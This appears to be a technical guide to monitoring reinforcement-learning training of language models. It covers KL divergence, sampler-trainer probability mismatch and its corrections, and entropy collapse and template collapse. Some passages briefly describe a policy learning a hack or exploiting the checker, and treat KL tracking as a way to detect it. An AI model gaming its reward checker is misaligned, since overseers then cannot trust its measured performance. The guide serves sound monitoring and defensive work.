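In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argue for limiting the chi-squared divergence, $\sum_a \pi(a)^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a) - 1$. Because it squares the policy's probability where KL takes a logarithm, it rises much more sharply when the policy favours something the reference almost never does, as the table's last column shows. It also limits how far the average of any score can shift, to at most the score's standard deviation under the reference times the square root of the divergence,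 and this bound doesn't require light tails. The researchers apply the divergence to how often a policy reaches each situation as well as to the choices it makes there.

It is much less practical as a dashboard metric. A sampled response with a log-ratio of 20 nats contributes $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million, so one response can dominate the estimate. Tracking the largest log-ratios in each batch serves a similar purpose and is easier to interpret.

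### When the reference moves, or there is no penalty

Some recipes, including Hugging Face's Open R1, periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a KL penalty. Each reset returns the KL to reference to zero, so its curve becomes a sawtooth that shows only the drift since the last reset.

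When the KL reference is reset during a run, adding up the KL from each interval doesn't give the total KL from the original checkpoint. Suppose ten intervals each end at 0.01 nats per token. If the policy moved in the same direction every time, it is about 1 nat per token from its starting point. If the directions were random, it is about 0.1 nats away, and if later intervals undid earlier ones, it may be closer. A team that uses resets should therefore keep the original checkpoint as a second reference for monitoring and mark every reset on the plot.

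Other recipes have no KL term. According to Shah and colleagues, the developers of DAPO dropped it to let the policy explore and to save memory. A trainer may then stop logging KL, as Hugging Face's does by default, but KL can still be measured without the penalty. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs and tracked KL throughout. The reference model can stay on disk between measurements. In a run with 2,048 rollouts per step, scoring 256 fresh rollouts every 20 steps means using the reference on only 0.6 per cent of the total.

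A measurement that takes less compute uses responses that the starting model wrote before training, stored with their token probabilities, so only the current policy has to score them. The mean of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi$ on these tokens estimates the KL in the opposite direction, from reference to policy. This estimate is sensitive to behaviour the policy has lost but only weakly sensitive to new behaviour. If a hack rises from 0.16 to 5 per cent of responses, the KL in this direction is at least 0.04 nats per response, compared with at least 0.12 in the usual direction. The measurement is a useful supplement for detecting forgotten skills, but fresh rollouts are better for detecting hacks.

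Splitting the KL by outcome makes it more informative for pass-or-fail tasks. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that an ideal update makes all correct responses to a prompt more likely by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. In practice, sampling noise and other errors change those proportions. The researchers propose a "conditional KL" penalty that limits this change without holding back gains in the success rate.

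For one prompt, the mean log-ratio over the policy's passing responses equals $\log(p/p_{\text{ref}})$ plus the KL between the passing responses of the policy and those of the reference, where $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are their success rates. If success rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the first term is $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ nats. If the mean log-ratio is 9 nats, the other 7.6 reflect a change in what passing responses look like. The policy may have settled on one legitimate method or found a way to exploit the checker, and someone has to read a few responses to tell which. This method works poorly on prompts that the reference almost never solves, because the estimate of $p_{\text{ref}}$ is then too uncertain.

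### Why a KL threshold doesn't transfer

The papers here report penalty coefficients and KL readings, but none gives a KL value tested as an alarm threshold. The readings also vary too widely to derive one from them. The forum user's GRPO run with a loss near zero ended at a KL of 0.00055, Mei and colleagues report a KL loss between 0.055 and 0.74, and Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiment with 60,000 samples reached about 10 nats.

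Mei and colleagues' formula averages KL over tokens, whereas the figure for the best of 60,000 samples covers a whole response. Over a response of 2,000 tokens, a mean of 0.055 would amount to 110 nats, which is 11 times the best-of-60,000 figure. Policy training uses much more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation, so this ratio doesn't mean the run is 11 times as overoptimised.

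Penalty coefficients are also hard to compare. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, Mei and colleagues used 0.001, and Shah and colleagues used 0.005 in their runs with old rollouts. A coefficient of 0.001 on the mean KL over 2,000 tokens gives the same penalty as 0.0000005 on the total KL. A coefficient's effect also depends on whether rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 10, and on whether the KL estimate is in the loss or the reward.

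A KL value that is safe for one team may be too high for another, even if both use the same formula. The second team's proxy reward model may have been trained on less preference data, or its starting model may already hack more often, so that the hack can spread at a lower KL. A team's own earlier runs are a better guide if they used the same starting checkpoint, prompts, length limit, sampling temperature and reward, and if the team measured true reward alongside KL.

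## Comparing the sampler with the trainer

Sampler-trainer mismatch means that a run trains on data from a slightly different policy. The mismatch should ideally be zero at every step, so any rise in it needs an explanation, whereas KL to reference has to grow as the policy learns.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. BF16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 256, 1 and 1 from left to right therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Most programs add in a more precise format, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

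A language model performs billions of additions per token, and the sampler and trainer order them differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a sampler that matches the trainer exactly, and traces the differences to kernels, the small programs that run on the graphics processor. Samplers use kernels built for fast generation, some of which don't work for training. Kernels also split long sums into blocks, and the split can depend on the batch size, so a token's probability may change with the other requests in its batch. Samplers that store weights in 8 bits to save time widen the gap.

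Mixture-of-experts models add a larger source of error. At each layer, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the top few. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one processes the token, and every later layer receives a different input. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw outputs of the sampler and the trainer. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the gaps were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, most gaps were equally small, but a few were very large, and these grew more extreme as the two programs chose different experts at more layers.

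### Off-policy training that nobody chose

Let $p_t$ be the trainer's probability for a generated token, $q_t$ the sampler's, and $m_t = p_t/q_t$ the *mismatch ratio*. Training is *on-policy* if the tokens come from the policy whose gradients the trainer computes, and *off-policy* otherwise, so any mismatch makes training off-policy.

The mismatch between sampler and trainer does practical harm by leaving in a term that should cancel. On-policy, an advantage that is the same for every possible next token has no effect on average. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) builds on earlier work showing that this cancellation fails when the tokens come from the sampler's distribution. The leftover term, called drift, pulls the trainer's policy towards the sampler's at positions where the expected advantage is positive,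 such as those on the way to a correct answer. It pushes the trainer's policy away where the expected advantage is negative, as it is after a mistake. Group averaging doesn't remove the drift, because it sets the mean advantage to zero for the whole prompt and not at each position.

A tiny gap per token can become a large gap per response, because log-probabilities add up. A consistent gap of 0.001 over 8,000 tokens totals 8, and $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$, so one program assigns the response about 3,000 times the probability that the other does. If gaps of the same size were positive or negative at random, they would typically total only about 0.09, a difference of 9 per cent. The gaps never cancel completely on average, because the mean of $\log q_t - \log p_t$ over the sampler's own tokens estimates a KL divergence, which is positive whenever the two programs' probabilities differ.

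### The comparison at step zero

Before the first update, the policy hasn't changed and no weights are out of date, so any difference between the sampler and the trainer comes from the software. The engineer can measure it as follows.

1. Load the starting checkpoint into both programs and generate a few hundred responses with the run's real settings, including its longest responses and its tool calls.
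2. Record each token's log-probability at the moment the sampler draws it.
3. Pass the token numbers to the trainer, not the decoded text, and compute the log-probabilities of the same tokens without updating the weights.
4. Calculate $\log m_t$ for every generated token, leaving out the prompt and any tool output.
5. Score the same responses again in the sampler with a different batch size, to see how far the sampler disagrees with itself.

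The pattern of the gaps helps to separate bugs from rounding.

| Pattern at step zero | Probable cause |
|---|---|
| Median $\log m_t$ far from 0 | Wrong weights, different temperatures, or a fault in the trainer's attention code |
| Small gaps up to one token, large ones after it | The two programs have different token sequences |
| Every gap between about −0.05 and 0, with top-p at 0.95 | The sampler reports probabilities after removing unlikely tokens |
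| Gaps centred on 0, a few of them large | Rounding, or different experts in a mixture-of-experts model |

Yu and colleagues caught a serious bug by checking the median mismatch between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities. Their trainer packed several responses into one sequence, and a fallback version of its attention code let each response attend to its neighbours. This corrupted the trainer's probabilities under every training method they tested. A correction formula would have treated the corrupted values as real mismatch.

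The sampler and trainer usually end up with different token sequences because the tokens were converted to text and back. The same word can be encoded as one token or two, so retokenizing the text may not reproduce the tokens that the policy generated.

Top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens, can also hide a mismatch. If the sampler reports its probabilities from before the cutoff, they may match the trainer's exactly even though it drew the tokens from a narrower distribution. Li and colleagues say the sampler must report the distribution it drew from. They avoided the problem by sampling at temperature 1 with no cutoff.

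### What to log during the run

Dong and colleagues measure mismatch as the standard deviation of $m_t$ over all tokens in a step. It rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 in their 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, but only from 0.0106 to 0.0108 in a dense 7-billion-parameter model over the same range of steps. A first reading will probably be of a similar order of magnitude, though values will differ with other software and hardware.

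For small gaps, the KL per token is about half the square of this standard deviation. The rise in the mixture-of-experts model would therefore increase the KL of an 8,000-token response from about 0.8 to 2.8 nats, assuming a few extreme tokens don't dominate the figure.

The standard deviation of the ratio is much more sensitive to errors where the trainer's probability is higher than the sampler's than to the reverse. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.0142. If the trainer then gives one token in a million a probability of 0.4 and the sampler gives it 0.01, the ratio for that token is 40 and the standard deviation rises to 0.041. If the sampler gives 0.4 and the trainer 0.01, the ratio is 0.025 and the standard deviation stays at 0.0142. In a trained model that Yu and colleagues examined, tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96 per cent of the variance. The trainer should therefore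 log the smallest ratio as well as the largest, and the share of tokens whose two probabilities differ by a large amount, such as 0.4.

A less certain policy also raises the standard deviation, even if the two programs agree as well as before. Yu and colleagues derive the identity

$$m_t - 1 = (1-p_t)\left(e^{\varepsilon_t} - 1\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the trainer's and the sampler's log-odds, $\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{q_t}{1-q_t}$. With $\varepsilon_t = 1$, the ratio is 1.86 for a token with probability 0.5 but only 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. In their measurements on an untrained mixture-of-experts model, the spread of $\varepsilon_t$ changed by less than a factor of two between the most and least certain tokens. If the standard deviation of the ratio rises while the spread of $\varepsilon_t$ stays flat, the policy has probably become less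 certain and the software hasn't changed. (The log-odds are infinite for tokens whose probability rounds to 1, so the calculation has to leave those out.)

Each metric should be split by response length, because gaps between the sampler and the trainer accumulate over a response and a fault in handling long contexts may appear only near the length limit. The sum of $\log m_t$ over each response measures the accumulated gap directly.

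Agent runs also need a split by tool turn. Software often rebuilds the conversation after a tool returns its output, which is a likely point for the token sequences to diverge. Unfamiliar tool output can also make the policy less certain, which moves the ratio further from 1. The experiments in this section used mathematics and image tasks, so this recommendation is based on reasoning, not measured failures.

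When the sampler works with older weights than the trainer, as in asynchronous training, a direct comparison mixes mismatch with the effect of the intervening updates. Li and colleagues separate the two with a third probability, which the trainer computes using the sampler's old weights:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta}{q} = \log\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}.$$

The term with $p_\theta/p_{\text{old}}$ is the policy lag, and the term with $p_{\text{old}}/q$ is the mismatch. Without this split, a slow sampler and a faulty kernel can produce the same alarm.

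### Evidence that mismatch alone can break a run

*When Speed Kills Stability* (2025), by Jiacai Liu, Yingru Li and colleagues, links collapses in reinforcement learning to mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. It attributes the mismatch to numerical differences, low-precision formats and kernels. In an ordinary run, however, mismatch occurs alongside other possible causes of a collapse, such as a high learning rate or a faulty reward.

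The VeXact study provides the cleanest test because its sampler and trainer compute identical probabilities, down to the last bit. The sampler uses the same model code as the trainer, with kernels whose results don't depend on the batch. The researchers trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used inference engine, making one update per batch so that clipping had no effect.

With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until about step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much less stable with vLLM than with VeXact.

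The researchers then trained the smaller model with GRPO and several updates per batch. This requires an importance ratio computed from each token's old probability, which the trainer can either recompute or take from the sampler's record. With VeXact, the reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and the sampler's probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. VeXact also did better in runs with two other random seeds and with a small Llama model.

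When both probabilities come from the trainer, the KL between the old and current policies can stay almost flat while the reward falls, as it did for 700 steps in the recomputed run. That KL couldn't include any disagreement with the sampler. A KL computed from the sampler's recorded probabilities would have included it, and in the run that used those probabilities, the KL rose noticeably.

A more detailed measurement revealed the problem while the KL was still flat. For each token, the researchers calculated $-(\rho_t - 1)A_t$, the part of the loss that depends on the importance ratio $\rho_t$, and averaged it separately for positive and negative advantages. They did this once with the trainer's old probabilities and once with the sampler's. With VeXact, the two versions were identical. With vLLM, the sampler's version stayed near zero, while the trainer's version shifted by an amount that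 depended on the sign of the advantage.

Using the sampler's probabilities corrects the importance ratio but doesn't make the sampler and trainer compute the same probabilities. In the first ten steps of a test on school mathematics, 17.3 per cent of token probabilities moved against the sign of their advantage after an update, but none did with VeXact. The zero is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so an update that moves one token's probability in the right direction can easily move another's in the wrong one. This result needs replication.

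### Why the mismatch can grow

Dong and colleagues tested several possible sources of the persistent bias that they blame for the growing mismatch in their 30-billion-parameter model.

The first experiments varied clipping, which engineers use to keep a run stable. The lower clipping limit was fixed at 0.8, and the upper limit was set to 1.2, 1.24 or 1.28. The mismatch between sampler and trainer grew fastest with the tightest limit, even though only about 0.35 per cent of tokens were clipped at step 400. The loosest limit clipped 0.13 per cent. GSPO, which applies one ratio to the whole response, clipped between 8.5 and 15 per cent and showed no abnormal growth, so the amount of clipping can't be the whole explanation. GSPO keeps or drops all tokens in a response together, while ordinary clipping removes individual tokens and changes their relative weights.

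To test this more directly, Dong and colleagues multiplied the weight of every token with a probability below 0.1 by 1.2, 2 or 3 in the stable GSPO set-up. The mismatch began to grow again, faster with larger factors, and performance fell without recovering. Reducing the weight of these tokens had a similar effect. Random weights that averaged 1 did not have this effect, which supports their view that bias matters more than noise.

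These experiments show that tightening the clip range in response to rising mismatch could make the mismatch worse. The evidence is too limited to show that clipping is harmful in general, because the comparison of limits covers one model and one task, and without any clipping the policy might have become unstable for other reasons.

How much mismatch grows appears to depend heavily on whether the model is a mixture of experts. Li and colleagues found that mismatch stayed roughly constant while policy lag grew, but they trained dense models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters for only 40 steps. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict Dong and colleagues, whose dense model also had mismatch that barely grew.

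### When one token spoils a response

Meituan's *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes collapses that began with one or a few tokens. The model handles text, images and audio, and the collapses occurred during training on image-understanding tasks. In affected responses, the sampler gave such a token a probability above 0.4, while the trainer gave it about 0.01. The average gap in the rest of the response was only about 0.001. The text after such a token became unreliable, and training on it made similar noise more likely.

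This failure barely changes the average gap over a response. In a response of 2,000 tokens, one gap of 0.39 raises the mean from 0.001 to only 0.0012. Meituan's team therefore plotted the number of responses with at least one gap above 0.4. This number rose along with entropy and the gradient norm before the reward declined.

Two corrections based on the mismatch ratio delayed the rise in entropy by only a few steps. The team instead discarded any response in which even one token's gap exceeded a threshold, along with responses of unusually high entropy. Training then remained stable, but the team used both filters together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

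A filter on the largest gap also removes long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 100,000 has a gap above the threshold, the filter discards about 1 per cent of 1,000-token responses and 8 per cent of 8,000-token ones. The discarded share is worth logging by length, because the filter itself could favour shorter answers.

### Choosing a correction

The most common correction is *truncated importance sampling* (TIS), which multiplies each token's loss by $\min(m_t, C)$, with a cap $C$ such as 2. Without the cap, the ratio would correct each token's probability exactly on average, but a single huge ratio can dominate an update. Sequence-level methods multiply the ratios over the whole response and cap or reject the result. Other approaches reduce the mismatch itself by using a more precise number format, replaying the sampler's choice of experts in the trainer, or matching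 the two programs exactly.

In the broadest comparison, Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics for about 87 steps. They varied only the method for handling the mismatch and used three random seeds per method. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Correction | What it does | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
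|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | Multiplies by $m_t$ | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | Caps $m_t$ at 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | Drops tokens with $m_t$ outside 0.5 to 5 | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop | Drops tokens whose two probabilities have a large KL | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| Seq-TIS | Caps the ratio of the whole response | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
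| Seq-MIS | Drops responses with an extreme ratio | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| GSPO | Uses one update ratio per response | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | Uses a more precise 16-bit format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | Caps $m_t$ more tightly for confident tokens | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

Corrected runs beat the uncorrected one in 25 of the 27 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between seeds. CIS consistently ranks first, but it is Yu and colleagues' own method, so this result needs confirmation from another team. The order of the other methods changes from model to model. GSPO has the second-best average on Qwen3-30B, but on Qwen1.5-MoE it is the worst method and leaves the model no better than before training. Responses in these runs were at most 1,024 tokens long, which is too short to test how well a correction handles gaps that accumulate over a long response.

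A badly chosen correction can be far worse than no correction. On Qwen1.5-MoE, lowering the TIS cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced average accuracy from 31.4 to 8.9. Another variant of CIS, which also raised very low ratios, scored 6.0. A team should therefore test any new cap in a short run before relying on it in a long one.

Evidence that higher precision helps is mixed. FP16 keeps eleven significant binary digits where BF16 keeps eight, and the VeXact study cites two papers that found FP16 made training more stable. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, FP16 improved the average by at most 0.3 points, possibly because all three of their models are mixture-of-experts models. Finer rounding makes the sampler and trainer less likely to choose different experts, but it can't guarantee that they choose the same ones.

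In the VeXact study, truncating individual tokens and also rejecting whole responses with a large accumulated mismatch kept a vLLM run close to the exact one. Rejection worked better with the mismatch ratio than with the importance ratio, which also contains the intended change in the policy. Exact matching needs no thresholds, but its kernels are slower, and the study tested it only on mathematics.

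The right correction also depends on whether the problem is mismatch or old weights. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using an on-policy accuracy of 46.5 per cent as the benchmark. They compared TIS with *score centring*, which removes the drift by subtracting the average gradient direction under the sampler's distribution.

| Method | 8-bit sampler (%) | Sampler with old weights (%) |
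|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| TIS | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centring fully compensated for the 8-bit sampler but did worse than TIS when the sampler's weights were old. No method in the table came close to on-policy accuracy with old weights, so loading new weights into the sampler more often may help more than a better formula. Li and colleagues suggest loading new weights when the *effective sample size* of the policy-lag ratio falls below one half. This measures how uniform the ratio is across tokens, and it equals one half when the ratio's standard deviation equals its mean. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below one half at step 11, when a run with TIS began to differ measurably from on-policy training.

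### How early the signal moves

Mismatch is the strongest candidate for an early indicator in mixture-of-experts models. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, it grew by 88 per cent in a run with falling entropy, and it grew faster when they deliberately distorted the token weights. Their results support watching the trend, but they didn't define an alarm or measure how much warning it would give. In *LongCat-Next*, mismatch and entropy rose at the same time.

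The trend in mismatch is less informative for dense models. Mismatch rose by only 2 per cent in Dong and colleagues' dense model, yet the VeXact experiments show that it can ruin a dense run. A flat curve may therefore mean that the same harmful bias has been present since the first update. The level at step zero and the largest gaps are more useful than growth here.

Mismatch can also reduce learning without causing a collapse. In Yu and colleagues' uncorrected run on Qwen1.5-MoE, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points, compared with 5.9 with their correction. Because accuracy still rose, an engineer could easily have thought the run was healthy. The step-zero comparison could have revealed the mismatch before training began, but measuring how much it reduced the accuracy gain would still have required a corrected run.

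Returning to an earlier checkpoint may not prevent a collapse once the mismatch has started to grow. Dong and colleagues report that neither restarting from an earlier checkpoint nor using different training data prevented it. The restarted run still has the same software and biased objective, so the team needs to change one of them before resuming training.

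## Entropy, gradient norm, clipping and length

A trainer can compute entropy, gradient norm, clip fraction and response length from numbers it already has, so most dashboards show them by default. All four also change in healthy runs, so an engineer needs to know what else can affect them before treating a change as a warning. In mixture-of-experts models, a growing sampler-trainer mismatch may be an earlier sign than any of the four.

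### What an entropy curve averages

At one token position, the policy's entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a),$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the policy is certain and 0.69 nats when it hesitates between two equally likely tokens.

The dashboard shows entropy averaged over many token positions, and papers compute this average differently. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) averages over all tokens in the sampled responses, while *No Free Lunch* (2025) averages within each response first, then across responses. If one response has 100 tokens with a mean entropy of 0.5 nats and another has 900 tokens with a mean of 0.1, the first method gives 0.14 nats and the second gives 0.30. With the first method, a change in response length can move the curve even if the policy's certainty hasn't changed.

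The full sum requires the whole distribution at every position. The average of $-\log\pi(a)$ over the tokens the policy sampled estimates it with less computation. Raising $e$ to that average gives the *perplexity* of the policy's own output, so falling perplexity and falling entropy on the same rollouts are the same signal.

Entropy readings are only comparable at a fixed sampling temperature. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a higher temperature substantially changed the entropy at the start of training. Logging the share of uncertain positions, for example those above 1 nat, also helps. A mean entropy of 0.2 nats could come from mild uncertainty at every position or from 2 nats at one position in ten, and the policy has real choices left to explore only in the second case.

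### How training uses up entropy

*Entropy collapse* is a fall in entropy to near zero, after which the policy gives almost the same response every time. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, offered the most influential account of it. Across many runs that did nothing to control entropy, it dropped sharply early on and performance levelled off as it ran out. The relationship between entropy $H$ and benchmark performance $R$ fitted

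$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a particular set-up. On this view the policy pays for performance with entropy, and the best it can reach is $b - a$, at zero entropy. With invented constants of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1.1$, performance is 0.19 at 0.6 nats, 0.43 at 0.3 nats and 0.60 at zero, so the second half of the entropy brings a smaller gain than the first. A team could fit the curve early in a run and estimate how much improvement remains.

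Cui and colleagues also derived what drives the fall. For a small update,

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\log\pi(a),\ \Delta z_a\right),$$

where $\Delta z_a$ is the change in a token's logit. Entropy falls when the update favours tokens that were already likely. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.9 and token B has 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. Raising A's logit by 0.1 lowers the entropy to 0.306, and raising B's by the same amount increases it to 0.345. Penalising a token has the opposite effect, so punishing a common token raises entropy and punishing a rare one lowers it.

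In a policy-gradient update, the change in a token's logit is proportional to its advantage, so entropy tends to fall when the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and advantages is positive. Cui and colleagues found that this covariance was mostly positive throughout training, because the tokens a policy already prefers tend to earn reward. *ENVS* (2026), which restates the result for PPO, GRPO and two related methods, adds that the entropy losses compound because each update samples from an already narrower policy.

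Their two remedies act on the few tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov blocks updates from some of these tokens, and KL-Cov adds a KL penalty to them. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's guide to running both methods in an open-source training library, KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as the level at which it plateaued under plain GRPO. The average benchmark score rose by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

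These gains also imply that the formula's constants change with the training method. If one curve described every run, these policies, with ten times the entropy, would have scored worse. A curve fitted before such a change therefore can't predict the ceiling after it.

### What later work changed

Clipping the importance ratio directly affects entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing the upper limit on the ratio raised entropy during training on mathematics, and removing the lower limit reduced it. The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. With a limit of 1.2, an update can raise a token's probability from 0.01 to only about 0.012 before its gradient becomes zero, while a token with probability 0.9 never reaches the limit because its ratio can't exceed 1.11. Part of a decline in entropy may therefore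 come from the team's choice of clipping limits. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that the interaction between clipping and entropy contradicts a prediction based on the covariance alone, and that studies disagree on whether entropy causes good performance.

Entropy can also fall when the policy learns nothing. Huang and colleagues, in their work on distribution matching, analysed training in which every sampled response gets the same reward, so the average update is zero. Random sampling still changes the policy, and because entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, these changes lower it on average. If a token's probability moves from 0.9 to either 0.95 or 0.85 with equal chance, the average probability stays the same, but the average entropy drops from 0.325 to 0.311 nats. Their theorem requires entropy to be similarly concave in the model's weights. It holds for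 a constant reward of either +1 or −1, and it concerns the long-run average, so single updates can still raise entropy.

The Skywork team found that faster entropy collapse generally went with worse test performance. Making more updates per batch sped it up, while larger batches and groups made little difference. So the number of updates per batch is a sensible setting to check when entropy falls unusually fast.

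A low entropy level alone is weaker evidence. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61 and 71 per cent of MATH500, a benchmark of competition problems. The best 7-billion-parameter model solved 77.2 per cent. The methods ranked differently by entropy than by performance, on both single and repeated attempts.

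### Ordinary learning or harmful collapse

Once a policy has found a reliable method, its entropy should fall. *No Free Lunch* reports that performance usually improves as entropy decreases. Harmful collapse also lowers entropy, so we can tell the two apart only with other metrics.

| Reading | Ordinary learning | Harmful collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt on held-out problems | Rises | Stops rising or falls |
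| Success in at least one of many attempts | Stays level or rises | Falls |
| Zero-variance groups | More groups that all pass | More groups that all fail |
| Entropy on prompts the policy still fails | Stays above that on solved prompts | Near zero |
| Final answers in failed groups | Several different ones | One wrong answer, repeated |

The measures in the top two rows can conflict, as they did for Aphale and Liu's most fine-tuned checkpoints. A policy that does better in one attempt but worse in ten is more reliable now but has less left to learn from. The last two rows are based on reasoning about how exploration works, not on a published test, but a team can compute them from stored rollouts.

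Very low entropy eventually slows learning even when rewards still vary. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that the policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.999, the gradient on that token's logit when it is sampled is only 0.001 times the advantage, because its probability can barely rise any further. Sampling a different token could change the policy much more, but the policy almost never does so.

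### Entropy explosion

The opposite failure is *entropy explosion*, in which the policy spreads its probability over more and more tokens until the text becomes incoherent. An entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards uncertainty, can cause this directly. The Skywork team found that the bonus's effect depended heavily on its coefficient and the training data. The danger is greatest when every rollout in a group fails, because the advantages are then zero and no reward signal counteracts the bonus. Penalties on common tokens also raise entropy.

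Trying to fix an entropy collapse can end in an entropy explosion. Verma trained a search agent whose entropy collapsed at step 30, and the next two versions of the run fell into what he calls the "entropy-explosion trap". In the fourth version, raising the upper clipping limit was not enough by itself. The fifth used Clip-Cov, and its entropy went through a damped oscillation. When entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma recommends checking it together with the spread of rewards and the response length.

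A sustained rise in entropy deserves quicker attention than a slow fall, because training on correct rewards normally lowers entropy. The engineer should first rule out a higher temperature, a looser clipping limit and a new mix of prompts as causes.

### Stable entropy, useless reasoning

Entropy shows how much a policy's responses to one prompt vary. It doesn't show whether they depend on the prompt. An agent that answers every puzzle with one of twenty stock plans, picked at random, can have a healthy entropy and ignore the puzzle completely. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this *template collapse*. If $X$ is the prompt and $Z$ the model's written reasoning, then

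$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z\mid X).$$

The usual entropy metrics track $H(Z\mid X)$, which measures how much the reasoning $Z$ varies for a given prompt $X$. Template collapse is a fall in the *mutual information* $I(X;Z)$, which measures how much the reasoning reveals about the prompt. Mutual information is infeasible to compute exactly for long texts, so the researchers estimate it as follows.

1. Take a batch of $P$ prompts with several rollouts each, and extract the reasoning from every rollout.
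2. Compute the probability of each piece of reasoning under its own prompt and under every other prompt in the batch.
3. Count how often the reasoning is most probable under its own prompt. This *retrieval accuracy* falls to $1/P$ when the prompt makes no difference, which is 1.6 per cent for 64 prompts.
4. For a continuous measure, compute

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{|Z|}\left[\log p(Z\mid X_{\text{own}}) - \log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} p(Z\mid X_j)\right],$$

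where $|Z|$ is the number of tokens, and average over the batch. The preferred version also divides by the batch's spread and smooths the result over training steps.

The team trained models, mainly a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, for up to 400 steps on puzzles, navigation and mathematics. They compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and filters on the training prompts. The best mutual-information measure had a rank correlation of +0.39 with task success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

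A correlation of +0.39 is useful but modest, and the entropy figures are close to zero. A correlation of −0.11 is too weak to support Wang and colleagues' claim that entropy points in the wrong direction. The comparison also somewhat favours their measure, because some runs changed the entropy bonus, which is designed to change entropy, while others used a filter that improved both mutual information and success.

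Their own results include exceptions. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, an engineer who relied on the mutual-information estimate would have stopped the better run, because a filter that kept only the best and worst rollouts for each prompt raised success from 12.9 to 16.8 per cent while the estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

In the run the paper plots in detail, mutual information fell before task success did. The paper calls this an early warning but defines neither an alarm nor an onset, so there is no lead time to report. Entropy was also somewhat informative. It spiked in the run without a filter, and an alarm on rising entropy might have caught the failure.

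The continuous measure can't exceed $\log P/|Z|$, which is 0.0104 for 8 prompts and 200 tokens of reasoning, and twice that for 100 tokens. Reasoning became much shorter in these experiments, which could by itself raise the raw measure. Retrieval accuracy doesn't have this limit, but a response that copies the puzzle before reciting a stock plan would score well on it. The researchers say the method needs no extra pass through the model, which is hard to reconcile with its definition. For 128 rollouts from 8 prompts, it requires 1,024 probabilities, and a trainer normally has only 128 of them. Using a small sample every 20 steps would limit the extra computation.

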